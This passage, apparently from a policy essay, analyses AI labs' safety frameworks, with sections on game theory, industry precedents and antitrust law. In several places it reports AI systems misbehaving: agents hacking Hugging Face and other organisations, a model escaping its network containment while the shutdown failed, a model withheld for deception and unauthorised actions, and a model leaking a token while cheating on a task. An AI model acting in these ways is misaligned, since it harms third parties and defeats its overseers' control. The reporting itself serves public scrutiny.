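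Anthropic's employees gave different answers. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn. Sam Bowman said that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. Thomas conceded that Anthropic and many of its employees, including him, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, which he called poor judgement.

GovAI's first reaction was negative, but it came to prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. It also noted that the old escape clause had made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to admit the change early, but argued that people had relied on the promises and that breaking them would make future coordination between labs harder. His objection matters more for coordination, because a rival that had planned on Anthropic pausing unilaterally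 would have been wrong and now has less reason to believe Anthropic's next promise.

### An assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma?

Anthropic's stated reasons fit an assurance game in which coordination failed for lack of trust. The company says it would match careful competitors, but it dropped its commitment to pause because it did not expect every competitor to be careful. In the earlier example, being careful was worthwhile only if a lab was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would be careful too.

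But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could have given the same reasons and made the same decision, because both games lead to haste when trust is low. A lab's support for a binding law does not show which game it is in either, because labs in both games prefer joint care to joint haste. To find out, one would have to see what the lab did when it was confident that its rivals would be careful and was still free to cheat. No leading lab seems to have been in that position.

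The timing of Anthropic's policy change counts somewhat against the assurance game. By Anthropic's account, no careless rival had yet forced it to make the change, and the old escape clause already covered that case. Mowshowitz objects that the new policy also allows Anthropic to cross a dangerous threshold first. Karnofsky replies that the old requirements were already distorting the company's work, and that a change at the last moment might have sent a much worse signal to other labs.

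Karnofsky also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company would rather race than have every company be careful, it is in neither game, and a careful lab cannot persuade it with promises.

The evidence seems to fit a mixture best. Anthropic may prefer to be careful if every other lab is, yet expect at least one rival to hurry whatever the others do. In the earlier example, a one-in-three chance of facing such a rival was enough to make a lab hurry. This reading relies on what Anthropic says about its own preferences. If it is right, clearer frameworks at the more careful labs would not have preserved the promise to pause.

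Some of the rivals that matter are also outside the United States. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. On this view, even a perfect agreement among American labs would not be enough without an international one.

### Whether the least careful lab sets the level

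One objection to competitor clauses is that they let the least careful lab set the standard for the others. Kaplan said Anthropic would do as well as its competitors or better if all of them were "transparently doing the right thing". Mowshowitz replied that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival is not reassuring, although he expected Anthropic to do much better than that in practice.

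OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival offers only limited protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stops 50 percent. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60 percent and still keep that promise. OpenAI also sets the condition that the change must not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. This might prevent such a drop, but OpenAI would judge whether the condition was met.

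The chip industry had the same problem without competitor clauses. Chipmakers did not keep to the roadmap's slower dates, because one that did could lose customers to a faster rival. An AI lab under similar pressure would probably loosen its safeguards whether or not its framework had a competitor clause. OpenAI's clause at least requires it to announce the change. But a clause also gives a lab a respectable excuse to loosen its safeguards sooner than it otherwise would.

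Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards works in the opposite direction, because a single careful competitor can raise the standard. But the promise applies only when the improvement would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, and Anthropic does not have to delay a model to achieve it. A better filter could therefore spread from lab to lab. A six-month delay for safety work probably could not, since its main drawback is that the lab falls behind rivals that do not wait.

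### What labs can see of each other

Anthropic admits in its appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or what their unreleased models can do. Chipmakers could at least buy a rival's finished chip and measure it.

Anthropic's risk reports are meant to make the company easier to judge. It publishes one every three to six months, setting out its evidence about each model's abilities, the safeguards in place and its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons depend partly on the risks that other developers already pose, it must also compare its models and safeguards with theirs. It must disclose any removals from the public version, and at least 200 employees see the full text.

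These reports can be slow to reveal a change. Each describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic generally discloses changes to its safeguards in the next report. If it weakened a safeguard just after that date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months. But when Anthropic decides that an internal model is significantly riskier, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days.

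GovAI's main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. Outside reviewers see a nearly complete report and can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic doesn't have to use them except in limited circumstances. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but they must have no financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

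In autumn 2026 both leading labs went further and let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

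METR now works inside both companies, so each has some reason to believe what METR reports about the other. This is the best evidence so far that labs could check on each other without handing over their secrets. But both arrangements are new and voluntary, and neither covers Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require such assessors. Until the law does, Anthropic is unlikely to get the strong evidence about all its competitors that its own clause requires.

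### What happens after a departure

The two clearest departures so far were changes to the rules. Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. It then allowed itself to release high-risk models with adequate safeguards. For another ten months, Anthropic kept its promise to pause. When it dropped that promise, it blamed competition in general, not a particular step by OpenAI.

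Anthropic's own change drew strong public criticism, but there is little sign that it hurt the company commercially. Seven months later, Karpf described Anthropic as ahead of OpenAI, profitable for two quarters in a row and preparing to go public. The change did lasting damage to Anthropic's credibility among people who follow AI safety closely.

GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In September, OpenAI instead called for more safety documentation. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face before then, so it was probably responding more to its own accident than to anything Anthropic had done.

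Rival labs also lack a good way to punish a lab that departs from its framework. In a repeated game, they can respond to a rival's haste by speeding up too, but if they lower their own safeguards to do so, they add to the danger that the frameworks are supposed to reduce. Anthropic's old escape clause had this weakness, though it also required the company to ask for regulation. Labs could try other punishments, such as refusing to do business with a careless rival, but competition law limits what they can do together.

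Public criticism can also target the wrong company. A reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people attacked Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they attacked OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously. If critics only criticize broken promises, a lab can avoid criticism by promising very little.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would give labs a more definite requirement to enforce. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. But it is not yet clear who would review the proof or who could make a lab stop.

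## The argument that safety frameworks are mostly signals

A framework written for rival labs would include the information they need to plan, such as test scores for unreleased models and the date when the lab expects to reach a threshold. Published frameworks contain little of this. They are more useful to legislators, business customers, job applicants and investors, who may want to know which dangers the company takes seriously and who at the company is responsible for them.

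OpenAI has openly used its framework in this way. In an update for the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported on the voluntary promises it made at earlier summits and presented its Preparedness Framework as evidence of progress. OpenAI had published that framework five months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promises cannot have been the reason for writing it. The audience for the later Frontier Governance Framework is even clearer, because OpenAI describes it as a public document about "specific regulatory obligations".

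Some critics see the frameworks mainly as marketing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes Anthropic's February 2026 policy change as dropping a "veneer of safety" that had helped the company sell itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

### If only some people could read it

We could learn something about the purpose of a lab's safety framework by asking whether the lab would publish it if only rival labs could read it, and whether it would if everyone except rivals could.

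| Would it publish for rivals only? | Would it publish for outsiders only? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The framework is a coordination device |
| No | Yes | The framework is a signal |
| Yes | Yes | Either purpose would be enough, or the lab needs the document for its own staff |
| No | No | The framework needs both groups of readers |

A lab can easily break a promise that only rivals can read, because no customer or journalist will know. Rivals may therefore believe a promise only if outsiders can read it too. This could explain the last row, since a lab that refused to write for rivals alone might still be trying to influence them.

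After 2016 the leading chipmakers did without a public roadmap but kept giving their suppliers dates in private, so suppliers must have been the readers they needed most. AI labs have done nearly the reverse. Six large companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where they could exchange plans, yet they publish their frameworks for anyone to read. Competition law may be part of the reason, since a private agreement among rivals could be riskier than a public document.

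Anthropic and OpenAI would probably still publish safety frameworks if their only readers were outsiders such as governments and investors, because governments have asked for frameworks and some now require something like them. It is much less clear that either company would write one only for rivals. Anthropic's appendix on competitors would make sense in a framework written only for rivals, but it also reassures investors that the company will not stop while careless rivals overtake it.

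### Promises that cost little to make

A careless lab can write a safety framework as easily as a careful lab can, so outsiders learn more from checking whether a lab keeps its promises than from reading its framework.

In the most systematic check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues studied an older set of promises, eight commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13 percent (4 points), though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

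The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five averaged just over 50 percent.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret scores zero, while a careless company can score high if it is good at signalling. Public information also does not show what a company would have done without the promise. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to report what they changed.

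Two other assessments examine the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores only what companies promise in them, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. With scores that low, a company could keep every promise in its framework and still fall well short of normal practice in those industries.

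The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' practices as well as their documents. Anthropic came first of nine with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade was a B+ for sharing information, a B− for safety frameworks, and a D+ for existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could exceed human abilities. Six companies failed that last category. The labs did best where outsiders can most easily see what they do. That fits the signalling view, but the grades may also differ because publishing a report is far easier than preparing for superhuman AI.

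Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This is more direct evidence that the promises were easy to back out of, because the companies changed them as their models became more powerful.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised and published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which criticises Anthropic, the company with the best overall grade. It appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories wrote that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports more specific charges from the center, including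 that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, and that it has lobbied to weaken safety bills.

The signatories ranged from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, also signed, although their index ranks Anthropic first of nine companies. Signing is consistent with that ranking if even the top company is not good enough.

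The statement is good evidence that many well-informed people no longer believe Anthropic's signal, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because it presents conclusions without new findings and one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded the rival lab xAI. Investors seem to have been less concerned than the signatories. Ten days later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a public company worth $1 trillion that was losing the allies who had helped to build it.

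### The chemical industry's promises

The chemical industry has a much longer record of voluntary promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At the end of the decade the American chemical makers' trade association started Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. In the program's first decade, the association expelled no member for ignoring the codes.

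King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that about 3,600 plants, belonging to some 1,500 firms, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They needed this comparison because emissions were falling across the industry, so members could truthfully report progress that the programme hadn't caused. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

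Firms with growing pollution problems may have had more reason to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, corrected for this statistically and still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But when the same researchers studied accidents, they found that membership made accidents about 69 percent less likely.

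The difference may arise because a chemical company suffers much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its pollution. If AI labs behave the same way, they will keep promises that protect themselves, such as guarding a model against theft, more reliably than promises that mainly protect other people.

Penalties also seem to affect who joins. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade associations' programmes. Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms in its industry, while a forestry programme that did expel members attracted the less polluting ones.

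Even without penalties, Responsible Care seems to have worked as a signal. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of the others. A programme can therefore improve an industry's reputation without making its members cleaner than other firms.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the chemical companies all shared one label, which a careless member could hide behind. Each AI lab has to defend its own framework, and journalists watch the few leading labs closely.

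### Two pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI's actions in August and September 2026 are the best evidence against the view that labs only make promises that demand little of them. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

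On 20 September, a research model instructed to work offline found a gap in the network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, abandoned the training run for the model involved, and planned a new one. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days.

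The incident was also a rare test of a published rule. In August OpenAI had written that it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. If this alert counted as serious, the run lasted about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably cost it weeks of sales. That month it also said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

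The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, more than a quarter of the period from July to September, though each stopped only part of the work. But a sacrifice is a good signal of care only if a careless lab would have had to give up more to make it. After the break-in, OpenAI faced a Senate investigation, and another accident would have hurt even a company that cared only about profit, so such a company would also have had a reason to pause.

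OpenAI was also short of computing power. Nine days before the September incident, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training might have freed chips to serve customers, which would have offset some of the cost of pausing.

The withheld model is somewhat stronger evidence, since OpenAI had already paid to train it. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, defended the decision by comparing the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But an ordinary carmaker would hold back such a car without any special concern for humanity, so OpenAI's decision may not reflect such concern either.

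### Whether the framework caused the delays

Only some of these delays involved a capability threshold in OpenAI's published framework.

| What OpenAI did | Reason it gave | Did a capability threshold call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements (from 7 August) | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking | Yes, if Astra was at that level |
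| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks (August) | The Hugging Face break-in and the doubt about Astra | Partly |
| Paused work on its most capable models (September) | A model had reached the internet | No |
| Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Deception and unauthorised actions | No |

The pause of 7 August is the best evidence for the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to act apart from that incident.

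The government may have given OpenAI another reason to delay Astra. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and to let officials approve access customer by customer. In August, OpenAI told the White House in advance that it would delay Astra. A company in this position might have slowed down even without a framework, if only to avoid a stricter request.

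In September a different kind of document, a safety case, mattered. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption proved false, OpenAI no longer had a sound argument for continuing. This is some evidence that written safety arguments can affect decisions. But this argument was about whether OpenAI could contain the model, a question that the model's level of ability did not settle.

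The framework probably caused part of the August slowdown and little of what followed. A clearer test would be a model that crossed a threshold when the lab had no recent accident, no government pressure and plenty of chips.

### A warning that is also an advertisement

When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, it said the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The announcement could alarm a bank's security team or persuade it to subscribe.

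How much a lab can profit from announcing that its model has crossed a threshold depends on what the threshold requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for having a powerful model brings in $3 million in extra sales. If crossing the threshold obliges the lab to spend $5 million on safeguards and delays, it loses $2 million by announcing the crossing, so it has a reason to doubt tests that show one. If the obligation costs only $1 million, the lab gains $2 million and has a reason to announce a crossing on thin evidence. Labs are therefore tempted to understate what their models can do when thresholds are demanding and to exaggerate it when they are not.

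Astra's threshold was fairly demanding, since OpenAI had to delay parts of the work and strengthen its security. The announcement was therefore probably more than advertising. But rival labs also read it, and they could conclude that they should prepare better safeguards, or that OpenAI was about to sell something they could not yet match.

Embarrassing disclosures are easier to believe. OpenAI probably did not win customers by revealing that its automatic shutdown had failed, or that an internal model had published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. But it may have expected some of these incidents to become public anyway.

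### How a signal can become binding

A lab may publish a promise to impress people, who may later hold the lab to it. Employees are in the best position to do this because they know what happens inside the company and are expensive to replace. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Journalists can add to the pressure, and so can courts if a law covers the promise.

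The earlier prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how much outside pressure it would take to make a lab keep a promise. In that game, a lab gained at most 2 by rushing instead of taking care. If outsiders notice a broken promise with probability q and their reaction lowers the lab's payoff by L, the promise binds when q × L is more than 2. L therefore has to be more than 2.5 if the chance of detection is 80 percent, and more than 10 if it is 20 percent. Vague wording lowers q, because a lab can argue that it kept its word.

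A lab can also rewrite a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The lab then faces bad publicity once, and the old promise no longer binds it. Anthropic now also has shareholders to satisfy, and *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that critics expect this to test its commitment to safety. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

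A signal to outsiders can still help labs coordinate. If a rival can see that employees and journalists would punish a broken promise, it has more reason to believe the promise. The chip roadmap also served two audiences. Its red entries helped researchers win public money, and its dates helped suppliers plan.

Something similar may have begun among AI labs. By August they had all adopted the word "pacing" for what they wanted to do, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rivals, and a few days later he said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). Legislators could take this as a reason to leave the matter to the companies, while Anthropic could take it as an offer.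 Anthropic later postponed some training and held back new models, but this may have had little to do with OpenAI, since Anthropic's own agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations.

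## What competition law and safety law allow and require

Two American AI labs that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. The chipmakers that drew up the roadmap were subject to the same law, but Congress had relaxed it for joint research.

### The roadmap's legal shelter

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those between rivals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses a private lawsuit under the Act normally pays three times the damage it caused.

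The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 made two main changes to U.S. antitrust law. It required courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it reduced what a venture would owe if it lost an antitrust suit. A venture that had notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would owe only actual damages, plus interest and legal fees. For $10 million of harm, it would owe a little over $10 million instead of $30 million. A 1993 law extended both changes to joint production.

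Under the 1984 act, a court could still find that a registered consortium such as SEMATECH was unreasonable, order it to stop and make it pay damages. Flamm describes the act as granting such consortia "limited antitrust immunity", and others use similar words, but this wording is misleading.

It is also hard to say how much the act mattered in court. Around the end of the 1990s, *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures* searched for cases that applied either law and found none. When a security software maker sued a venture set up by computer companies, the appeals court said in 1998 that the venture's registration had "no direct importance" for the issues before it. Joint research was also possible before the act, since the Semiconductor Research Corporation dates from 1982, according to the National Academies. The act probably helped mainly by reassuring company lawyers.

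The government gave further reassurance by paying for some of the work and taking part in it. Flamm puts SEMATECH's planned budget at $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department, and says the two sides agreed to end the subsidy in 1996. Federal officials also convened the workshop that led to the roadmap and attended the first roadmap meeting. Firms could reasonably expect that the government would not prosecute them for a plan it had helped to write, although the officials' presence did not make anything legal.

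Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the amended act excludes agreements to restrict output from its protection. The act would not have protected chipmakers if they had agreed to return to a three-year cycle to earn more from each generation. The roadmap was legally safe largely because it helped firms build new chips sooner, whereas some AI labs want to coordinate to slow down.

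### Three kinds of agreement between AI labs

| Agreement | Nearest equivalent in the chip industry | Likely legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Share methods of testing for dangerous abilities | SEMATECH's joint research | Rule of reason, with lower damages if the labs register |
| Adopt a common security standard | Standards for 300-millimetre wafers | Usually the rule of reason, but riskier if the standard shuts out competitors |
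| Delay the release of certain models | A joint return to the three-year cycle, which never happened | Possibly illegal per se |

Sharing test methods is the easiest case to defend, yet labs have been cautious even about this. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests the labs may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

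Labs have been just as careful about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model to copy its abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that its members had been "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation by Chinese labs, and had not discussed how to counter it. Registration does not help much, because it suits a formal venture better than a researcher who needs to warn another lab the same day, and an official opinion from the Justice Department or the FTC often takes months. But Just Security also accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, so clearer law would not necessarily make the labs share much more.

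Security standards are a harder case, because a standard can exclude companies. Suppose the leading labs agreed that every frontier developer should keep its model weights on one type of secure hardware. A start-up might be unable to afford it, and makers of other hardware would lose sales. Since 2004 the law has given standards organisations protection similar to that of registered research ventures, but this does not cover the companies that take part in the standards organisations. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought a standards body could deal with safety within existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

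An agreement to delay a model is the most dangerous legally. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published in June 2026, Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a safety test, its developer stops work on it and tells the other labs, which stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the labs set this up:

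- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work.
- If the labs sign an agreement with one another, a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output and condemn it per se.

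Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI labs, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a lab would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

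Felstead also notes that the commitment, notification, checking and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. Two labs therefore create more evidence against themselves the more openly they show each other that they will be careful.

### A lawsuit over public statements

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely in public, on 12 September. That day, Amodei published his essay on pacing, and the leaders of the other three companies replied in agreement. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking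 for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

Amodei's essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Both remarks are now part of the complaint, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

Under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, the plaintiffs' complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Four executives endorsing an idea on the same day may not meet that standard, especially if nobody promised a particular delay. But the suit could still make labs more guarded. A lab that wants rivals to know its plans now has a reason to phrase them as decisions it would make whatever its rivals do, so rivals learn less about how the lab would respond to them.

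### Whether to grant an exemption

Competition enforcers have offered little guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since sought public comment on a replacement. In September 2026 an American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

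Guidance would have limited force anyway, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Guidance on cybersecurity had the same problem. In April 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing information about cyber threats, but companies remained unsure, and Congress passed an explicit exemption 20 months later.

On 23 July 2026 two senators and two House members, from both parties, introduced a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself dangerously. Companies could share information about these risks. They could also agree to delay training or releasing a model, provided they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were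 addressing and what they would restrict.

This would go well beyond the 1984 act, because an agreement that qualified would not violate antitrust law at all. To qualify, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That could be difficult for the leading lab, because a six-month stop by all the labs would preserve its lead, and a plaintiff could argue that this was part of the purpose. The government could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

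The bill would keep the companies' notices secret, so outsiders would have trouble checking whether a delay was really about safety unless the companies chose to explain it. However, labs might be able to write penalties into a contract and have a court enforce them, which could make it worthwhile to be careful even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Just Security's article supports the bill, and its authors had advised the sponsors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves labs more room for safety work than the debate suggests.

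Others distrust the labs' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety regulation while also seeking permission to limit development together. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors.

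These suspicions are reasonable, since the same agreement could both reduce danger and protect profits. But they are a stronger argument against a broad exemption than against one for sharing tests and warnings, because such sharing does not keep any product off the market. The exemption's prospects in Congress are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but by December labs still had no such exemption.

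### Laws that make frameworks compulsory

Felstead sees a simpler way out. If a law required labs to stop at a certain threshold, they would not need an agreement, and obeying a law is not a conspiracy. No American or European law does this yet. The laws that exist require each large lab to write a framework of its own:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
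| What the lab must publish | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| Must it follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| Who checks | The state's attorney general, who can sue | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
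| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | In use since 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must explain in their frameworks how they set thresholds, test models, protect model weights and manage the risks of using models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms starting at thousands of deaths, and this difference helps explain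 why the company wrote a separate document for regulators.

In California, labs must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The state does not require outside audits, and labs can use a framework without official approval. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports. Its law originally differed more from California's, but the governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring the two closer.

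Signing the European code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements. Signatories give the AI Office their full framework and a safety report on each model that poses what the act calls systemic risk, so European officials see much more than the public or a rival lab does. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases.

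### Federal bills and the Paris Call

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would set up research centres to test AI models and have government auditors examine how well companies protect model weights. It would also renew the 2015 exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, which Congress had extended only until the end of September.

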